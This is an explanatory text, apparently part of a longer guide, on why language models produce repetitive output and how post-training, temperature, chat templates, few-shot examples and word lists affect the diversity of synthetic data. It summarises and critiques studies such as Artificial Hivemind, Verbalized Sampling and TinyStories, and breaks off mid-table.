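The prompt "Write a story" leaves the setting, characters and plot to the model. The resulting stories are the baseline that examples, word lists and other additions change. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five versions of this request, such as "Tell me a story", to a small OLMo model, GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, repeating each version 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse", 48% contained "keeper" and more than a quarter contained the name "Elias". At least one of 11 such words appeared in 88% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, and 56% of Claude's stories were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

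Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot queries and collected 50 answers per request from each model. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Adding a second model to a pipeline may therefore add little variety.

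Random pairs from the whole pool of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but this comparison exaggerates the effect because any two answers to one request share a subject. A fairer baseline would be people's answers to the same requests, some of which would also call time a river.

### Narrow training examples

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model to predict example replies token by token. A model that fits the examples well also reproduces their variety. If one or two other models generated all the examples, the new model learns the narrow range of those examples.

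Fine-tuning doesn't have to reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent model replies to a prompt match, and divided it by the same probability for human replies. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do. On questions from three opinion surveys, three of the four small models they tested started with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After fine-tuning on enough human answers, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured structural similarity instead, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than people. Fine-tuning lowered the ratios that were above 1 and raised those below it, bringing both closer to 1.

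### Rewards for typical answers

After fine-tuning, developers usually train the model on rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward R. Developers often subtract a penalty when the model moves too far from an earlier version of itself, the reference model. For a given prompt, training then tries to maximise

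E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[R(y)] is the average reward, π is the distribution of replies from the model in training, π_ref is that of the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model, aims at the same solution.

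*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) works out how this solution affects variety. Suppose the reference model gives two replies the same probability, and one gets 0.1 more reward. With β = 0.001, a common setting, the better reply becomes e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10^43. If two replies get equal rewards, their relative probabilities don't change, so a good answer that was rare remains rare. Even perfect training can therefore produce a model whose replies vary little. GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the reward to favour good answers with a low reference probability, and the resulting models gave better and more varied answers.

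*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the first term, the average reward, and treats the penalty as counteracting it. The formula is compatible with both accounts. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model's variety, but neither term directly rewards variety.

These arguments don't explain why the most common answers should gain when many are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward for reply y to prompt x as

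r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the reply's real merit, ε is noise, and α measures how much raters favour text that the base model finds probable. Substituting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and the most probable replies become more probable while the rest become less so. Suppose the base model gives the lighthouse keeper's names from the earlier temperature example, Elias, Thomas and Maren, the same probabilities as before, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The names are equally good, but raters slightly prefer familiar ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6, and the probabilities become 0.985, 0.015 and 0.00002.

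*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the reply with the higher probability under a base model, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. However, more typical replies may also be clearer, which would be a good reason to rate them higher. The estimates use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply, so they support a positive α but don't give a value for γ.

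### The chat format

Software normally wraps a request to an assistant in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Developers use the same markers in post-training, so a model may learn to associate them with a narrow range of replies.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five small models the same requests with and without the chat template. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the difference. Keeping the template but asking the model to be creative raised diversity on eight of nine tasks, but output was more varied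 than without the template on only one.

On 805 general questions, a reward model scored answers higher when the template was used than when it was removed. An assistant without its template may also wander off the subject, which raises diversity scores. Yun and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on instructions without any markers. On most tasks its output was more varied than that of a model fine-tuned and prompted with the template, and its answers to the general questions were better. This is stronger evidence that the format itself affects diversity, although it comes from only one small model.

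### Where in training the variety goes

The developers of Olmo 3 published the model after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these versions to measure the loss of diversity at each stage. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average embedding distance. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

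| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Two other models wrote the fine-tuning examples for Think, which reasons before it answers, while the examples for Instruct came from more sources. Instruct was fine-tuned from the already fine-tuned Think model, so the broader examples restored some of the lost variety. This supports the explanation that narrow examples reduce variety, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways. The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

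The lost variety was mainly in meaning. On story prompts, the average distance in meaning between Think's outputs fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge model also rated Think's stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was mistakes. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on one coding test.

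Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace the lighthouse stories to particular training documents, which they could do only for OLMo. Of 78,958 stories in its post-training data, 3,053 contained one of the 11 words. The share rose from 3.0% of stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in DPO and 10.9% in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the later stages contributed more than expected from their size.

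However, the count doesn't establish a cause. DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected replies, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones, so it is unclear whether the preferences favoured lighthouses. In addition, many of the training stories were fan fiction, presumably written in reply to requests for particular characters, so stories written in reply to equally open requests would be a better comparison. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving safe stories about lighthouse keepers, but they did not test this.

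### Why a higher temperature helps little

If post-training acts like a low temperature, a high temperature might counteract it. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) expresses temperature as an exponent, 1/T, on each probability, so T = 6 would exactly cancel γ = 6 in the example with three names.

But the same temperature applies to every token, including the many places where only one token makes sense. Suppose that at such a place the right token has a probability of 0.999, and 50,000 wrong tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

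| Temperature | Elias | Thomas | Maren | Right token elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.00002 | 0.999 |
| 1.5 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.0007 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.0004 |

At a temperature of 1.5, the keeper is still called Elias 94% of the time, while more than a quarter of the tokens at the other place are wrong. Real models spread their small probabilities less evenly, so errors would increase more slowly, but the text can still become incoherent long before the names become equally common. Developers can prevent this by excluding the least likely tokens, but a strict cut-off also excludes the name Maren.

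Experiments also show the limits of raising the temperature. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2 and used min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, but 61% of similarity scores still exceeded 0.8. Wu and Farnia found that OLMo's short continuations matched the entropy of its training text at a temperature of about 1.9. Their distribution still differed from that of the real continuations, and another model rated them less plausible. In a test on programming problems, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that a model solved the most problems in 100 attempts at a temperature of 2.6. Even then, its correct solutions scored 0.175 for structural difference, compared with 0.264 for a model fine-tuned for variety.

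Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased diversity, though by less when they used the chat template. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* therefore overstates the problem when it calls the temperature setting "useless" after preference training.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes changing the prompt to ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee together with their probabilities. When asked for one joke, the model is most likely to give the most typical one. According to the paper, when the prompt asks for a distribution, the most likely reply is a list that reflects the range of jokes in the base model's training text.

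The paper tested this on poems, stories and jokes, with 30 texts for each topic from each model. The scores are average embedding distances, as percentages:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per call | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five texts per call | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five texts with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five texts without mentioning probabilities accounted for 59% to 89% of the improvement. This may be because the generator has the earlier texts in its context when it writes the next one. The probabilities seemed to matter more when people judged the diversity of stories. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated it 2.74 for single texts, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

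The method also produced better training data. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 maths questions with each type of prompt, another model answered them, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each set. The model's average score on three maths tests was 40.7% before fine-tuning. It fell to 34.5% after training on questions requested one at a time, but rose to 42.1% with questions requested in lists and 45.5% with those requested in lists with probabilities.

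*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from the probabilities. It asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid answers and measured the share of valid answers they found. Adding probabilities raised this share from 92.4% to 93.8% for a small Llama model and lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

Separate calls can still return similar lists, as the repeated exam questions in Lingo and Chhajer's experiment showed.

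### Lost or rarely sampled

Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a post-trained model can in principle still write anything the base model could. But in the example with three names, a developer would need about 47,000 calls, on average, to see Maren once. Developers who want such answers therefore need to know whether a different prompt can make them common again.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes during generation cannot fix the lack of diversity alone. They mainly tested making the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on the harder tasks and did not restore diversity. *Verbalized Sampling* concludes that much of the base model's diversity survives, because its prompts recovered about two-thirds of it in one test. The remaining third may be lost, or a different prompt may be needed to recover it.

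Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, also argue that models can still produce varied text. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination, and sent each prompt to 16 models, which produced about 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model. Matthews and Hamilton call this laziness because the models can produce a wide range of rhymes but rely on a few.

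The poems show that the repetition isn't due to the models knowing too few rhymes. They are weaker evidence of how much variety one prompt can yield, because the models answered 70,680 different prompts. A rare word in a poem about prison may be there because of the subject, and might never appear in a thousand replies to "Write a poem". The study didn't include base models, so it can't measure what post-training removed. It also didn't check the quality of the poems, and some of the rare words were French or errors, such as "unwavsystem" for "unwav'ring".

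The comparison with human poets is also uneven, because each model wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human collection contains. In those 1,442 published poems, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for only 12% of rhymes. A larger collection has more different pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and tends to cover a larger share of the rhymes.

Texts could also have varied words and rhymes but repetitive plots. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that after post-training, stories varied less in how they opened and how their emotional tone developed, even when developers used methods designed to preserve diversity.

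## How the examples in a prompt shape what is written

When a prompt without examples produces repetitive text, developers often add a few sample texts. Nadăs and colleagues report that the output then tends to suit the task better, but the generator may repeat patterns from the examples. Whether the whole corpus becomes more or less diverse depends largely on how similar the examples are and whether the program changes them between calls.

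### What a generator takes from its examples

Suppose a developer wants letters of complaint to an online shop and puts these three in the prompt:

- Dear Sir or Madam, I ordered a kettle on 3 March and it has still not arrived.
- Dear Sir or Madam, I ordered a lamp on 9 May and it has still not arrived.
- Dear Sir or Madam, I ordered a desk on 12 June and it has still not arrived.

The generator then writes a fourth letter, one token at a time. All three examples open with the same greeting, so that greeting becomes very probable. After "I ordered a" the examples differ, so the probability spreads over many products, including some that the prompt doesn't mention. After the date the examples agree again, so the next words will probably be "and it has still not arrived". Each example stops after one sentence, which makes a second sentence unlikely.

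The new letter's format, topic, register and length all come from this process. Nothing in the prompt indicates that letters can also be about broken goods.

Reif and colleagues use the term "syntactic overfitting" for generated texts that have the same or nearly the same grammar as the examples. Besides the music requests, they had PaLM 2, a Google model, write lines for a dialogue agent from a few handwritten examples. The output contained many questions beginning "what is your favorite" and many sentences about what "I" or "we" like or love to do. These case studies don't report how often the patterns occur. They also don't compare the output with text generated without examples, so some of the repeated patterns may come from the model itself.

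Examples can influence a model even when they contain no coherent sentences. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues*, Pu, Wan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model Ernie continue Chinese conversations in the role of fictional characters. In one test, they provided five example conversations but shuffled the words within each turn and the order of the turns. A model trained to rate replies still scored the resulting replies higher than those written without examples: 0.160 against 0.147 for GPT-3.5, 0.173 against 0.155 for GPT-4, and 0.445 against 0.345 for Ernie. The three models may have picked up the vocabulary of informal conversation from the shuffled words. The evidence is fairly weak, because the rating model's scores had a correlation of only 0.38 with human experts' scores.

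### From imitation to verbatim copying

A more mechanical process can reproduce exact phrases. Current language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One type, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If the prompt contains "it has still not arrived" and the model has just written "still", an induction head makes "not" more likely. Each copied word lengthens the match between the new text and the example, which can make the example's next word even more likely.

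In an extreme case, Pu and colleagues gave models examples that all began with the conversation the model had to continue, each followed by a human-written reply. Only five replies existed for each conversation, so prompts with more than five examples repeated some of them. As the number of examples rose to eleven, the models' replies grew closer to the human ones until they were verbatim copies. Pu and colleagues call this reinforcement, meaning that repeating a context and response together strengthens the link between them.

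A score for similarity to human replies rose throughout, so a developer who relied on it would have mistaken the copying for an improvement. Instructions did not reliably prevent the copying. When a prompt told GPT-3.5 to refer to the five examples, its replies received better ratings, but the model was essentially reproducing the examples.

These conditions are unusual because every example had the same context as the request. A data pipeline comes close to them if it always generates the same kind of text and draws its examples from a small pool with many near-duplicates.

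### Four ways to supply examples

A pipeline can use no examples, send the same set in every call, draw a new set from a pool for each call, or include texts the generator wrote earlier. The complaint letters illustrate how these designs differ.

Suppose the developer has 100 real letters: 40 about late deliveries, 30 about broken goods, 20 about billing and 10 about rude staff. Without examples, the generator writes about these topics 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of the time. With three examples in the prompt, assume that it takes the topic of one of them, chosen at random, 60% of the time. Otherwise it chooses a topic as it would without examples. A thousand calls then produce, on average:

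| Examples in each prompt | Late | Broken | Billing | Rude staff | Total entropy of topics (bits) | Within one prompt | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0 |
| The same three, all about late deliveries | 880 | 80 | 32 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| The same three, about late, broken and billing | 480 | 280 | 232 | 8 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Three drawn from the 100 for each call | 520 | 260 | 152 | 68 | 1.67 | 1.38 | 0.29 |

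A fixed set of three similar example letters cuts the entropy of the topics by nearly half. A fixed set of three varied examples raises it, but letters about rude staff become even rarer than without examples, because none of the three covers that topic.

Drawing a new set of example letters for each call gives every topic in the pool a chance to appear. There are 161,700 ways to choose three letters from 100, so differences between prompts could add up to 17.3 bits to the entropy of whole letters. They add only 0.29 bits to the entropy of topics, because many sets contain the same topics and the examples have no effect 40% of the time. Resampling also varies the phrases available for copying, an effect not measured in the table.

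When the examples include the generator's own output, each text can affect later ones. Self-Instruct, a method from 2022, builds a collection of tasks this way, starting with 175 written by people. Each prompt shows eight tasks from the collection, six written by people and two by the generator, and a filter discards new tasks that overlap too much with existing ones.

The human-written examples help prevent drift. Suppose the first examples in the complaints case are real letters and all later ones come from the generator's previous round. The share of letters about late deliveries rises from 40% in the real letters to 52%, 59% and 64% in the first three rounds, and eventually reaches 70%, the same as without examples. If six of every eight examples are real, the share settles at 54%. This calculation leaves out the filter, which would remove some letters on common topics, and assumes that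 a topic's influence is proportional to its share of the examples. If repetition strengthens copying, as it did in the dialogue study, the share could climb beyond 70%.

A model's earlier output can also reduce repetition, as it seemed to when prompts asked for five poems or jokes at once. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared requests for one description of software requirements per call with requests for twenty. Asking for twenty lowered a measure of repeated phrases by 25–28% and the average similarity between texts by 22–28%. Self-Instruct is a different design because its prompts present texts as examples, which encourages the model to imitate them, whereas a request for twenty texts implies that they should differ.

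### Generation with and without examples

*Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) compared five prompts on six tasks, such as detecting emotions in tweets and sorting news headlines by topic. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 texts for each task and prompt. The first prompt contained no examples. The next three contained one, three and five examples, respectively, from a pool of 100 real texts. The fifth contained no examples but included a topic from a list of 500.

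Repeating a plain request usually produced the least diverse texts, and sampling topics produced the most diverse, with prompts that included examples in between. This agrees with the complaints example, in which drawing from 100 texts made the corpus more diverse. But the prompts also differed in wording. Several one-example prompts asked for something "similar", such as a review of a similar product, which may have made the output more repetitive than the example alone would have.

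On one task, the most diverse text was the worst training data. BoolQ requires a model to read a passage and answer a yes-or-no question about it. Li and colleagues noticed that many synthetic questions gave away their answers through words such as "only" and "few", as in "Did the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involve one rover?" They counted these questions and trained a small classifier, RoBERTa, on each set. They then had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions as web searches and trained the classifier again. F1 is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

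| Prompt | Questions with telltale words | F1 before rephrasing | F1 after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled topic | 230 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| One example | 131 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Three examples | 90 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Five examples | 57 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Plain request | 11 | 0.71 | not tested |
| 1,000 real questions | 31 | 0.77 | not applicable |

Li and colleagues say that the telltale words were frequent only with prompts that contained examples. Their counts contradict this, since the highest is for sampled topics without examples, and the count falls as more examples are added. More likely, as they also suggest, the prompts specified the answer in advance and the generator's choice of words gave it away. But that doesn't explain why the plain request led to so few questions with these words.

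Diversity also depends on the type of model. *BARE* (2025) gave three seed examples to the base version of Llama-3.1-70B and to the version trained to follow instructions. One task was to write posts for online discussion groups on 20 topics. In 500 posts, the base model covered 19 of the topics. The instruction-tuned model covered 14 according to the main text, or 12 according to a chart's caption. The base model's texts were also less similar to one another in every domain except a coding task, where it repeated phrases from the examples.

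In BARE, short for Base-Refine, a base model writes the first drafts and an instruction-tuned model refines each one. The aim is to combine the base model's variety with the instruction-tuned model's reliability.

Post-training may also make a model less responsive to the examples in its prompt. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that post-training can reduce "in-context steerability", roughly the ability to match a distribution shown in the prompt when it differs from what the model usually produces. If a model hardly responds to its examples, changing them in every call adds little variety.

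### Choosing examples by clustering

Examples picked at random from a pool tend to be common kinds of text. To include rarer kinds, developers can convert the texts in the pool into embeddings and sort them into clusters of similar texts. They can then put examples from different clusters into one prompt, or take each prompt's examples from a different cluster.

*SampleLLM* (Gao, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses the first option to generate rows of data for recommender systems. It sorts the real rows into as many clusters as there are examples in a prompt, then fills each prompt with one random row from every cluster. This makes every set varied, but gives small clusters as much weight as large ones. If the four complaint topics were the clusters, a thousand letters would include about 158 about rude staff. The real proportion is 100 in a thousand, and random sets produced 68.

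Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching*, took the other approach. Their method, SynAlign, gives every real text an uncertainty score, which is at first the same for all. It selects the text with the highest score, together with its nearest neighbours, as one example set. The scores of those texts fall to zero and the scores of similar texts fall partway, so the next set comes from a different region. The similarity between texts i and j is

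κ(e_i, e_j) = exp(−‖e_i − e_j‖ / 2τ),

where e_i and e_j are their embeddings and τ controls how far the effect of each selection spreads. If τ is too small, the method keeps returning to densely populated regions, and if it is too large, the selection becomes almost random.

Putting similar examples in each prompt makes the texts from that prompt less varied, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole corpus less varied. In the complaints example, if each prompt contains three letters on one topic and the program draws the topics in their real proportions, the corpus has the same mix of topics as with random sets. The only change is that differences between prompts contribute 0.68 bits to the entropy instead of 0.29.

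SynAlign doesn't show the examples to the generator when it writes the final texts. A model first summarises their attributes, such as the product and the writing style, and the generator works from the summary, so it has no example sentences to copy. Classifiers trained on the results were slightly more accurate than those trained on texts written directly from examples. Accuracy rose from 94.4% to 94.8% on news and from 83.2% to 83.8% on Amazon reviews. (The study's table appears to have these two column headings swapped.)

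Because SynAlign deliberately seeks out unusual texts, the proportions in its output may be wrong. Ren and colleagues therefore give each synthetic text a weight ω_j and choose the weights to minimise the average, over many random directions θ, of

[(1/N) Σ_i θ·e_i − (1/M) Σ_j ω_j θ·e′_j]²,

where e_i are the embeddings of N real texts and e′_j those of M synthetic ones. They then draw texts according to these weights. This formula compares only the average embeddings, so a narrow corpus with the right average would also do well. Weighting also can't supply kinds of text that the generator never wrote. For film reviews, the synthetic vocabulary had about 1,000 different words with simple prompts, 7,900 with SynAlign before weighting and 7,400 after. The real reviews had 13,000. These counts are comparable only if the corpora are of similar size.

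*Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (Lopez, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing a prompt's examples by clustering with choosing them at random. The researchers sorted 5,000 radiology reports into 50 clusters and took a central report from each. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote new reports from prompts that contained five of these 50 reports, five from a random set of 50, or no examples. For each of five medical conditions, the researchers trained a classifier on 50 real reports and 375 synthetic ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a report with the condition above one without it. The average AUROC was 0.94 with clustered examples, 0.88 with random ones and 0.90 with none, compared with 0.98 when all the training reports were real.

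However, the 50 reports in the clustered pool were also the 50 real reports in the classifier's training data. A more varied set of real reports could have improved the classifier by itself, so the benefit may not come entirely from the prompts. Comparing random examples with no examples is fairer, since the classifier was trained on randomly chosen real reports in both cases. That comparison shows no clear benefit from examples.

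In a broader test, *Use Random Selection for Now* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024) compared eight strategies for selecting examples against choosing examples at random and using none. The test covered every combination of three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, seven datasets and three random samples of real texts, which gave 63 cases. For each case, the researchers recorded which of the ten options produced the best classifier. If all ten were equally good, each would come first in about six cases.

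On test data from the same source as the examples, random selection won 20 times. Choosing one real text at random and adding the texts most similar to it won 16 times, while adding the least similar texts won only four times. Varying the examples within a prompt therefore did not help here. The more elaborate strategies seldom beat the better of the two baselines, and only slightly when they did. The study measured classifiers rather than the diversity of the text, but its results give developers little reason to use a complex strategy when they can select examples at random.

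### How similar, how many and in what order

Pu and colleagues also measured how similar examples affect diversity. For each conversation, they generated 15 replies, kept the five with the largest combined vocabulary and averaged several diversity scores:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Ernie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character and conversation only | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.690 |
| Plus five random examples | 0.686 | 0.679 | 0.706 |
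| Plus five examples with similar conversations | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.698 |
| Plus five replies to the same conversation | 0.667 | 0.658 | 0.701 |
| Plus written instructions, no examples | 0.684 | 0.704 | 0.720 |
| Plus instructions and five random examples | 0.696 | 0.710 | 0.718 |

Random examples increased diversity for all three models. The study says random examples gave much more diverse replies than similar examples did, but the scores differ by less than 0.01, and for GPT-4 the similar examples scored slightly higher. The study kept only the most varied five of 15 replies, which may have hidden larger differences. For GPT-4 and Ernie, written instructions increased diversity more than examples did.

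The number of examples matters most when the set is fixed. A set of three letters can easily leave out a topic, while 50 random letters would probably include all four. If the program draws a new set for each call, then under the assumptions of the complaints example, the number of examples doesn't affect the final mix of topics. Larger sets make the prompts more alike, so more of the variety comes from sampling within each prompt.

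More examples can still improve quality. In the dialogue study, GPT-3.5 needed seven examples to exceed the quality it reached with written instructions alone, and Ernie needed nine. GPT-4 didn't reach that level even with eleven.

If the instructions are detailed, the number of examples may hardly matter. Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, generated test questions for a chatbot that social workers use in American schools. Their study used GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompt included a specification, written with the social workers, of who uses the chatbot, what every question must contain and what should vary. The program drew new examples for each run from a pool of 16, and changing the number of examples had little effect on the quality of the dataset. This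 is one of the few recent experiments to vary the examples while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, but it covers only one subject and a small pool.

There is less evidence on the order of examples. When Pu and colleagues chose examples with similar conversations, they put the most similar one last, just before the request. The models' replies then resembled the later examples more than the earlier ones. This didn't happen with random examples or with examples that shared the same conversation, so position alone doesn't explain the result. However, the study didn't test similar examples in a different order. Shuffling the examples in each call would at least prevent one text from always being in the same position.

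### Narrower text or more realistic text

Examples that narrow a corpus may still be worth using if they make it more like real text. In the study of radiology reports, a clinician who tried to tell synthetic reports from real ones correctly identified 96% of the synthetic reports written without examples, but only 52% of those written from clustered examples and 56% of those written from random ones, which is close to guessing. Only one clinician took part. Examples seem particularly useful for radiology reports because radiologists write in a terse style that an assistant may not adopt by default.

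When similarity was measured with embeddings, however, the reports written without examples were as close to real ones as those written from clustered examples. Both averaged 0.82, while reports written from random examples scored only 0.73. The embeddings evidently missed whatever distinguished the reports without examples from real ones. Li and colleagues also found that texts from all five of their prompts were about equally similar to real texts, and they warn that embeddings may overlook differences in wording and structure.

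Ren and colleagues measured the distance between whole distributions of embeddings, so lower numbers mean a closer match to the real data:

| Method | Film reviews | News | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts without examples | 0.192 | 0.047 | 0.093 |
| SynAlign, random selection of its output | 0.008 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| SynAlign, weighted selection | 0.008 | 0.052 | 0.107 |

Weighted selection gave the closest match only for film reviews, although the study states that it did so consistently. Simple prompts came closer on the other two datasets. Even so, on all three datasets, classifiers trained on real data plus SynAlign's weighted output were more accurate than those trained on real data plus text from simple prompts. On news, for example, one classifier scored 94.8% with SynAlign and 94.0% with simple prompts.

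Real examples are most useful when they represent the texts that the downstream model will process. If they come from too narrow a source, they can make the generated corpus too much like that source. In tests by Cegin and colleagues, using no examples never produced the best classifier when the test data came from the same source as the examples. When the test data came from elsewhere, such as restaurant reviews for a classifier trained on tweets, using no examples produced the best classifier in 10 of the 63 cases, and random examples did so in only six. The most successful strategy, best in 14 cases, had the generator first write a set of texts, from which the program chose the least similar as examples.

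Copying can also raise a realism score. Truong and colleagues, for instance, measure how close the generated questions are to the example questions, so exact copies would score very well. They also use a diversity score, which would fall if the copies repeated a few examples.

Developers who draw new examples for each prompt can test for copying more directly. They can count the phrases each text shares with the examples in its own prompt, then count those it shares with the examples in another prompt chosen at random. Phrases that are common in that kind of writing will add about equally to both counts, so a higher count for the text's own prompt is evidence of copying.

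## What asking for particular words does to the text

A prompt with examples contains whole sentences that the generator can copy, whereas with a word list it has to write its own sentences around the words. A prompt can require certain words, offer a choice of words, forbid some, or include words unrelated to the request.

### How three words spread a corpus

The best-known recipe of this kind comes from Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*. They wanted stories simple enough to train very small models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote very repetitive ones. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program then did the following:

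1. It drew one verb, one noun and one adjective at random.
2. It drew a random set of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral.
3. It put both into a fixed template, which asked for a short story in words that a three-year-old would probably understand.

One prompt asked GPT-3.5 for a story with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending. In the story, a girl called Lily decorates her room in an ancient house. Thunder frightens her, the house shakes and the roof falls on her decorations. Each required word makes related words more likely, so "thunder" leads to a dark sky and a frightened child, and a different noun would have led to a different story.

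The number of possible combinations grows quickly with each required word. Eldan and Li don't give the size of each group, but if each has 500 words, one noun allows 500 different prompts, a noun and a verb allow 250,000, and all three words allow 125 million. A million stories would use each noun about 2,000 times, but only about 4,000 pairs of stories would share all three words.

If all 125 million combinations are equally likely, they can add at most 26.9 bits to the entropy of the corpus, and less if "happy" and "glad" lead to similar stories. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variety in a prompt reaches the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, varied keywords or short outlines scored between 0.46 and 0.55 with Qwen3-4B, while random strings scored below 0.01. The score divides bits per token of text by bits per token of outline, so it is useful for comparing methods but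 isn't the actual share of variety that reaches the text.

### Why the openings stay the same

The required words can appear anywhere in a story, and "Once upon a time" goes equally well with thunder or a spoon. If O is the opening of a text and R is the rest, the information that the text gives about its prompt splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(X;O) + I(X;R|O).

Required words can make the second term large while the first stays close to zero. The template's fixed part still makes a traditional children's opening likely in every call. Sentence frames such as "there was a little girl named" also persist because they don't depend on the required words.

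Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, counted four-word phrases in a tenth of TinyStories and a tenth of their own corpus, SimpleStories. These were the most common, with the share of stories that contained them:

| TinyStories | Share | SimpleStories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
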